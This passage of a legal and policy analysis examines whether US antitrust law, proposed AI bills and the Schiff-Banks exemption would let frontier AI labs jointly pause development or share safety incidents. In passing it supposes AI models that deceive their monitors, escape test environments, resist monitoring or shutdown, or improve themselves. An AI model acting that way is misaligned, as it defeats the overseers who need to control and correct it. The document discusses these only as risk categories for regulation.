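Implied immunity requires a federal regulator with power over the conduct the plaintiff challenges. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the Commerce Department power over frontier labs, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth among lawmakers. All four would give the government a way to stop a dangerous model. For immunity, a lab that joined a pause agreement would need a regulator that could also review the agreement itself.

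### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from their June discussion draft. Obernolte introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the labs' safety frameworks and license outside assessors called independent verification organizations. Only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain one of these assessors.

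Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each lab would still choose its own risk thresholds. The government's strongest power would be an emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation.

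The Secretary would have to make that finding about a particular model. If one lab's model attacked a hospital's computers, the Secretary could halt that model, but not a rival's merely because the rival was training something similar. The July bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on this ground. The bill therefore provides no way to pause the whole industry, whether the government orders the pause or the labs propose it.

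The verification organizations are the closest thing in the bill to the self-regulatory bodies that the SEC supervises. An applicant for a license must submit a plan that includes its benchmarks and its procedure for correcting problems, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. This review resembles the SEC's review of NASD's rules. But NASD's members were the dealers it regulated, whereas a verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry, so a consortium of labs could not get a license.

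Several labs might hire the same assessor, and its benchmarks could then slow all of them. Because the statute would require each lab to hire an assessor, a plaintiff would have to show that the labs had agreed on which assessor to hire or on what it would demand.

Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself. The July version would have blocked new state rules on frontier AI risk. Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

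### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On December 3, he announced the MONITOR Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill goes further and would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, which compares the three congressional proposals.

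A licensing agency would have more power than CAISI does now, but licensing a product is different from supervising agreements about it. For example, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the FTC challenged a deal in which the maker of an FDA-approved generic testosterone gel agreed to keep it off the market until 2015 in return for payments from the brand-name company. The Supreme Court let the FTC's case proceed under the rule of reason. The main dispute was about patents, but the FDA's licensing power did not protect the agreement from antitrust review.

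Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

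CAISI could use that power to slow every lab at once, which makes the SAFE AI Act the proposal most relevant to a pause. As the comparison describes it, though, CAISI would set requirements for companies, not review agreements among them. The sponsors also show little enthusiasm for self-regulation. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her as saying that "no industry gets to police itself." That remark would not help the labs if a judge looked at the act's history for signs that Congress wanted them to restrain one another.

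Anthropic's draft bill would create the weakest regulator. A model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and could not set standards for what counts as a safe one (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

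The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. This would badly weaken a claim of implied immunity, because Congress would have chosen judges over the agency to make the central safety decision. A lab could then hardly use Breyer's argument from *Credit Suisse* to claim that judges are unfit to hear a dispute about a pause.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the regulator could act on | Antitrust savings clause |
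|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July; Trahan released a revision in November | Each developer's framework and models | None in the sponsors' July summary |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 | Each model, before release | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Each developer's models and rate of progress | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues |
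| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic has promised revisions | One model at a time, through a court | None mentioned by Hashim |

A savings clause can be a single sentence that a summary can easily omit, so the final wording of each bill could change the answer in the last column.

The June draft did address antitrust in one place. Roll Call reported that it would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Such an extension could help labs exchange incident reports that describe attacks. But it could hurt labs seeking wider immunity, because a judge might conclude that Congress had considered information sharing and exempted only one kind.

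State antitrust law might still apply even if a court found implied immunity from federal antitrust law. The July FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable state laws, which include state antitrust statutes. A state attorney general could cite that provision in a suit over a pause.

### What the bills' prospects look like

None of the proposals is law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a more favorable Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto what they pass.

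The outgoing Senate made little progress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any one senator can stop such an attempt by objecting. Senators were also negotiating a separate draft that month. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

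Anthropic's draft bill may change before anyone introduces it. After safety advocates attacked it, the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Revising that wording would not by itself give the Commerce Department more power.

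### When the government orders the pause

A regulator that could order every lab to pause would remove most of the antitrust problem without creating an immunity. The leading case is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords challenged a rent control ordinance that voters in Berkeley, California, adopted in June 1980. The ordinance tied rents to their level at the end of May and let a city board adjust the ceilings. The landlords argued that the Sherman Act overrode the ordinance because it fixed prices.

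The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because the city, not the landlords, had set the rent ceiling. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that if the landlords had agreed among themselves to stabilize rents, a wish to help their tenants would not have excused them under antitrust law.

Justice William Brennan, the only dissenter, would have struck down the ordinance because it eliminated price competition. That objection would be weaker against a federal AI order, because Congress can choose to restrict competition.

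Suppose the SAFE AI Act passes, CAISI orders three labs to increase their training compute by no more than 50 percent a year, and each lab complies. Subscribers would get the slower improvement that the *Buist* plaintiffs complain about, but under *Fisher* they would have no section 1 claim. The labs would not need to prove that CAISI had supervised them well or that antitrust law conflicted with the order.

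Marshall recognized an exception for "hybrid" restraints, in which the government merely enforces a decision made by private firms. One of his examples was *Midcal*, in which California enforced prices set by wine producers. A limit on AI development could also be a hybrid restraint. If the labs secretly agreed on a growth rate, each proposed it to CAISI as its own limit, and CAISI enforced it without examining it, the government would only be adding a penalty to a restraint the labs had chosen. Marshall also warned that a private conspiracy might hide behind a scheme that officials appeared to control, though he found no sign of one in Berkeley.

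Labs could lose this protection by doing more than the order requires. For example, the Commerce Secretary might halt three models under the FRONTIER Act, with final orders that expire after 90 days because the danger has passed. If the labs then promised one another to extend the halt by six months, no official would have imposed that agreement. They may jointly ask the Secretary for new orders, because the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects lobbying, but they may not substitute their own agreement for an order.

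Many safety advocates prefer government orders for reasons unrelated to antitrust. In a September 16 letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter, asked Senate leaders to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). If Congress follows that advice, labs will have less reason to seek immunity. But the main reason to let labs trigger a pause is that engineers who have just seen a model fail may act faster than a regulator that must make its own findings.

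### When the regulator reviews what the labs agree

Suppose Congress goes further than any of the four proposals. It creates an agency that licenses frontier models and lets the labs form an industry body to propose pause thresholds. The agency can approve, rewrite or reject each threshold, and the statute does not mention antitrust law. The body adopts a threshold that says all members must stop training larger models once any member's model can take over a well-defended company network without help. They resume when a fix passes a test. A model crosses the threshold, five labs stop training larger models, and a subscriber sues.

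In the first version, the agency is six months old and has issued no rules. The labs satisfy the first and fourth of Breyer's factors, because the agency has authority over the thresholds and Congress passed the statute to regulate frontier training. They do not satisfy the second, because the agency has not yet used its authority. The labs would cite the SEC's long inaction in *NASD*, but the SEC knew what it was tolerating, and six months of inaction by an agency that is still hiring does not imply approval.

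The risk of conflict, Breyer's third factor, is harder to judge. The agency might later approve a threshold that a jury had found unlawful. That possibility was enough for immunity in *Gordon*, where the regulator had a long record on the subject, but not in *Otter Tail*. The new agency has no such record, so a judge would probably let the subscriber's case continue.

The judge could still postpone the antitrust suit. In *Ricci v. Chicago Mercantile Exchange* (1973), a trader accused a commodities exchange and others of conspiring to take away his membership. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put his antitrust suit on hold so that the federal commodities regulator could first consider whether the exchange had followed its rules. A similar delay would give the AI agency time to review the threshold, but the labs would still face treble damages if the agency rejected it.

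In the second version, seven years have passed. The agency has held hearings on a dozen thresholds, rejected two and tightened several others. It considers the effect of each on competition, and courts can review its decisions. Its rules let the labs' engineers discuss how a model failed a test but forbid them to discuss its successor's release date.

The labs now have a strong claim on all four factors. If the agency has approved the threshold, treble damages for obeying it would undermine the agency's decision, as they would have in *Gordon*. The rules on meetings create the other kind of conflict, seen in *Credit Suisse*, because a jury could easily confuse permitted discussions with forbidden ones.

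The subscriber could still cite *Philadelphia National Bank*, where the Comptroller's approval did not protect the merger. The agency's hearings and the provision for court review would help the labs distinguish that case but would not guarantee immunity.

Even a successful immunity claim would have limits. If the five labs also agreed not to cut subscription prices during the pause, they would probably have to defend that agreement on the merits, since limiting price competition has little to do with reviewing safety thresholds. They would have similar trouble if they followed one of the two thresholds the agency had rejected, because a jury needs no expertise to see that they adopted a rule the agency had already refused in writing. Kling's broader standard might still protect them in that case, because the agency was actively reviewing the subject.

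The third version adds a savings clause that names antitrust law, like the one in the Telecommunications Act. The labs then lose their claim to immunity, however thorough the seven years of review, and the subscriber's suit would survive a motion to dismiss on that ground. The labs could still use the agency's approval as evidence that the pause served a real safety purpose, which might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

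The agency could solve the problem by ordering each lab to observe the threshold, if the statute gave it that power. The savings clause would not prevent this. It preserves the Sherman Act, but under *Fisher* a lab that obeys a government restraint has not made an agreement. The agency would have to decide on the threshold independently, because automatically approving the industry body's proposals would look like a hybrid restraint.

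### Whether to leave immunity to the courts

The best argument for a statute that leaves immunity to the courts is that Congress cannot predict what cooperation a new regulator will need. An exemption written for pauses in training might be useless if the main danger later comes from models already in use. Courts that follow *Silver* can protect new kinds of cooperation as the agency begins to supervise them, and only as far as the statute requires. Labs would generally have little protection until the agency had done some work. A bill that does not mention immunity might also be easier to pass, because Senator Hawley opposes any exemption.

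This protection would come late. The defendants in *Gordon* waited about four years for a final ruling, and those in *Credit Suisse* waited more than five. During a similar wait, a lab's lawyers would have to advise it without a ruling, and the risk of treble damages might discourage it from cooperating at all. The delay matters more in AI than it did on Wall Street because most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it, while Hashim and colleagues reported in November that some people expect recursive self-improvement as soon as the summer of 2027.

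A statute that doesn't mention antitrust could also give labs more protection than Congress wanted. As in *NASD*, pervasive regulation might eventually shield agreements that the statute's sponsors never discussed. Members of Congress who disagree about antitrust could all vote for a bill that omits it, each expecting a different result in court.

Congress has written more precise exemptions before. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, competing ocean carriers may agree on rates and capacity if they file the agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission. The agreement normally takes effect 45 days later and is then exempt from antitrust law. The Commission can ask a court to block an agreement that would unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. Unlike state-action immunity, this exemption does not depend on whether an official actively supervised the agreement, because Congress wrote the exemption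 into the statute. Congress could demand more of AI labs, such as written approval of a threshold and an expiry date.

For a pause agreement, a statute that addresses immunity explicitly is better than one that doesn't. The labs would be limiting output, so they face per se liability if they wrongly assume they are immune, and that risk would be greatest during the agency's first years. Congress could exempt only the thresholds that the agency approves and add a savings clause that keeps antitrust law in force for everything else, including prices and launch dates. Schiff has also pursued an express exemption, in a separate bill with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Statutory silence would be less of a problem for an incident exchange, because courts already judge information exchanges under the rule of reason.

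## Whether labs need an immunity at all

An exemption is worth having only if antitrust law stops cooperation that would make AI safer, and the labs disagree about whether it does. OpenAI's policy chief sees no need for an exemption, while Google has endorsed a Senate bill that would create one. Antitrust specialists are also divided. Some would keep the law as it is, some want the enforcement agencies to explain it or Congress to change it, and others suspect that the leading labs want an exemption to protect their own position.

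### Leaving the law as it is

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published the experts' answers in November without naming them. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of them also wanted guidance from the agencies.

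One expert conceded that fear of liability may discourage useful cooperation but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions." The expert suggested that a standard-setting organization could work on safety under current law. Another expert thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could accommodate any legitimate cooperation the labs need.

Courts have experience with safety standards that competitors help write. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, which protects electrical wiring, had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled against the largest steel-conduit maker, but it recognized that safety standards can help competition if an association bases them on objective expert judgment and keeps members with a financial interest from biasing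 the process. A shared test for dangerous AI capabilities could meet those conditions.

In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane also says the three labs can coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver, and he compares their work to safety cooperation among airlines. The comparison suits an incident exchange, since airlines that warn one another about a faulty part still compete for passengers. It fits a pause agreement less well, because the labs would be holding back the product itself.

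The main weakness of leaving antitrust law unchanged is that a court might treat a ceiling on training as a naked limit on output and condemn it as illegal per se. The labs would then have no chance to show how narrowly they had drawn the ceiling. Experts who trust the rule of reason to protect the labs assume that a court would apply it.

### Asking the agencies for guidance

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they judge collaborations among competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in late 2024 without replacing them, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new ones.

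Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that some technology companies had said they needed guidance. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who wants "clear rules that distinguish genuinely harmful collusion from productive, welfare-enhancing cooperation". The research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks made similar requests. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se.

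A lab can also ask the antitrust agencies about a specific plan. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct a firm describes, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favored these procedures, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane object that the agencies often take months to answer. That delay would matter a great deal for a pause that nobody had planned, but less for an incident exchange, because the labs could submit the exchange's rules before anything went wrong.

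Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though one expert prefers it to a statute because an agency can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes. A business review letter, for example, would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, though a judge might have found its reasoning persuasive. The agencies tried guidance in 2014, when companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyberattacks. They declared that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", but Schnabel and Crane say that enough uncertainty remained for Congress to pass an exemption 20 months later.

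The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection short of immunity. Courts judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the agencies is liable only for actual damages rather than treble damages. Schnabel and Crane think the act will rarely help with AI security, because engineers who need to warn one another quickly have no formal venture to register.

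### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) sponsored it in the House. The senators presented it mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) quotes supporters as different as Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

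Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, argue that some useful cooperation goes beyond sharing information. A recent executive order asks labs to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. If several labs thought 90 days would be safer, each might fear losing customers by waiting alone, but an agreement to wait together could look like a limit on output. Labs would face the same difficulty if they wanted to slow distillation by first releasing new models only to trusted partners. One lab doing this alone would achieve little if Chinese companies could copy a comparable model from a competitor.

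The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* protects exchanges of information or assistance between companies about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It also protects agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk.

The bill defines six covered risks. Four are theft or misuse by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; AI that substantially helps someone build a biological or cyber weapon; AI that disrupts critical infrastructure; and AI that makes itself much harder for people to monitor or shut down. The other two are AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these, and vulnerability to unauthorized access.

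An incident exchange would clearly qualify. A report that a model had deceived its monitors concerns one of the covered risks, and the labs could share it without notifying anyone. The receiving lab would have to use it for security and maintain reasonable internal controls on other uses, such as keeping it from the sales department.

The bill also covers a pause agreement if the labs first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must identify the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Labs that stop training because one of their models can help design a pathogen could write that notice easily. A general promise to improve models more slowly, like the pacing Amodei proposed, would be harder to justify because it isn't tied to a particular danger.

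Both protections require the labs to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other aim. A pause that also saved each lab billions of dollars in computing costs would invite the argument that safety was not its only purpose.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the labs would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing only that their account is more likely true than not. But a judge can rarely determine a company's purpose on a motion to dismiss. Subscribers who sued over a pause could probably demand internal emails about the pause's commercial advantages, and the labs would lose much of the early protection that makes an immunity valuable. The bill does not reduce the damages they would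 owe if the defense failed.

The bill's exclusions for price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information limit only the sharing of information, although the sponsors' press release describes them as if they applied to the whole bill. An agreement to fix subscription prices would still be illegal, because it is not a delay or limit on AI. It is less clear whether a boycott would be illegal. If the leading labs agreed to deny a smaller company the use of their models, they could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI to reduce a security risk, but they would have to prove that they had no substantial commercial purpose.

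The Attorney General has a small role. The labs can begin a pause as soon as they have sent the notice, without the Justice Department's approval. The Attorney General may ask a court to stop an action that violates antitrust law, but if the labs prove their purpose, the government must show that the pause is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. It cannot stop a sincere and useful pause on the ground that the pause harms customers too much. The government must also keep the notice confidential, so subscribers and smaller competitors might not learn of the agreement.

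The bill offers labs more protection from private suits than any of the other sources do. It borrows its definition of "antitrust laws" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with federal law. A lab that met the bill's conditions should therefore have a defense in most state cases too. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the cybersecurity act was running on a stopgap that expires on December 11, 2026, so Congress might still want to write the definition out in full.

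The sponsors have looked for a faster route than a separate vote. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that they had tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal republished, that the bill already contained the exemption.

### Latta's earlier amendment

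Latta had offered a different version on June 18 as an amendment to another House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the same burden of proof and nearly the same list of risks, but it protects less cooperation and gives the antitrust agencies more power.

| | Schiff-Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Incident exchange | Covered without notice | Covered without notice |
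| Pause agreement | Covered after notice | Unclear: covers exchanges of information to coordinate a delay |
| Who receives notice of a delay | Head of the Antitrust Division | Attorney General and FTC |
| When the exemption fails despite the labs' evidence of good faith | In an injunction case, if the Attorney General shows that the conduct would increase security risks | If either agency determines that the labs are in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive |

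The amendment would let labs exchange information "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" that delay or limit AI. A plaintiff could argue that this protects the labs' discussions but not any agreements that result. The labs would point out that they must notify the agencies of a "proposed coordinated delay", which would make little sense if the delay remained illegal. They might win, but courts disfavor implied exemptions, and the July bill avoids the problem by naming "agreements". The amendment clearly protects an incident exchange, but for a pause, it may protect only the planning.

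The amendment's enforcement terms are also less favorable to the labs. An agency could remove the exemption on its own determination, and it could consider harm to competition in deciding whether to do so. Labs might pause for months and then learn that the FTC considered the pause unreasonable. For people who fear abuse, the amendment's main advantage over the later bill is that officials could consider how a pause would harm customers.

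### The fear of helping the leaders

On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

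Ferguson is concerned about the leading labs combining a pause with expensive safety rules that newcomers could not afford. A pause alone would bind only the labs that join it, giving other companies a chance to catch up. If the leaders also obtained the rules, they could stop racing one another without worrying about newcomers catching up. The Schiff-Banks bill does not include such rules, and smaller developers could use its exemption too. But several labs are asking Congress for both an exemption and safety rules. In response to the concern about newcomers, OpenAI says the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced labs and leave startups alone.

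Smaller competitors have made a similar accusation. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who called the request "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an obvious interest in the dispute, but Cohere might also have to follow standards it did not help write.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". One of the Chamber's experts wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to avoid the risks. If a public agency sets the limits, it can consider people left out of the labs' negotiations, including subscribers and smaller developers.

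But not all critics of an exemption want public rules. President Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity "a hoax", and Ferguson said regulation itself could be a barrier to entry. Attorney General Todd Blanche was more cautious and declined to prejudge an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked federal regulators as well as Congress for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The White House accord of September 29 contains no antitrust protection.

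If Congress enacts neither an exemption nor safety rules, each lab will keep deciding for itself when to stop. That preserves competition, but it leaves in place the commercial pressure that led some labs to ask for help.

### Whether safety can justify less competition

Most of this disagreement depends on whether a gain in safety can excuse a loss of competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that it cannot. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to offer unrealistically low prices and then do careless work that would endanger the public.

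The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a court applying the rule of reason may ask only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for a particular industry. It called the engineers' argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court cited the case in *Alston* (2021) when it refused to give college sports special treatment for serving other social goals.

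This decision is an obstacle to a pause agreement. The labs would argue that competition pushes them to build dangerous models before they know how to control them, and the engineers made a similar argument about buildings. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The size of the danger is the better distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, but the Court didn't specify in its 1978 opinion how large a danger would have to be.

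The labs would do better to argue that the pause improves competition. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and a business that doesn't trust the industry may refuse to buy any advanced model. A shared safety test could inform customers and increase demand. The Court left room for such arguments when it accepted that some ethical rules, such as a rule against deceptive bids, may promote competition. But a plaintiff would argue that the labs could achieve the same benefit less restrictively by publishing the test results and letting customers choose. The labs would then have to explain why they also needed a ceiling on training. If they were honest, they would probably say that customers might buy the dangerous model anyway, which is the argument the Court rejected.

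Labs could defend an incident exchange without claiming that competition is harmful. Engineers could have shared reports on failed bridges and still competed for every contract. Similarly, a lab that learns how a rival's model escaped its test environment can fix its own model and sell a better product. The labs would still have to keep commercial plans out of the reports.

One U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert cited the 1978 decision to argue against the view that current law is already flexible enough. The expert warned that if the law lets firms suppress competition as much as safety requires, agencies and courts will have to weigh safety against competition, which they are not equipped to do, and other industries will ask for the same treatment on behalf of other social goals. The expert wanted guidance instead. Guidance can explain how to run an incident exchange, but if the expert is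 right about the 1978 decision, it cannot make a court count safety benefits in a private lawsuit over an agreement to pause development.

Congress can decide that some competition in frontier AI is too dangerous, as the Schiff-Banks bill would do for a limited set of risks, or it can have an agency set the limits. Under *Professional Engineers*, courts cannot accept the danger of competition as an antitrust defense, so the case for legislation is much stronger for a pause agreement than for an incident exchange.

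### Whether legal fear has stopped cooperation

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In testimony that Schnabel and Crane quote, he said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but he named a specific discussion they had not had and gave antitrust law as the reason.

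Other evidence is less direct. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading labs often say off the record that their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that cautious in-house lawyers would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of different labs. A March 2026 article in Lawfare argued that the perception of risk alone can deter a cautious company. Startups may be even more cautious, since they have fewer lawyers to review a proposal and less money to survive a mistake.

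Fear of antitrust law has evidently not prevented all cooperation between labs. On September 9, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to develop standards with other labs "with or without government support". He wanted the standards to cover when development should slow or stop. Altman then said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and Lehane revealed that joint work was already under way. The Forum's members had also exchanged some safety information for years. However, OpenAI's confidence does not make the joint work legal.

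The public evidence that antitrust law has stopped a pause is much weaker. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every lab to suspend its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. Schnabel and Crane, who consider fear of antitrust law a central obstacle, also accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep the labs from cooperating. An exemption would let the labs negotiate a pause more freely, but they would still need a way to verify that every lab had stopped.
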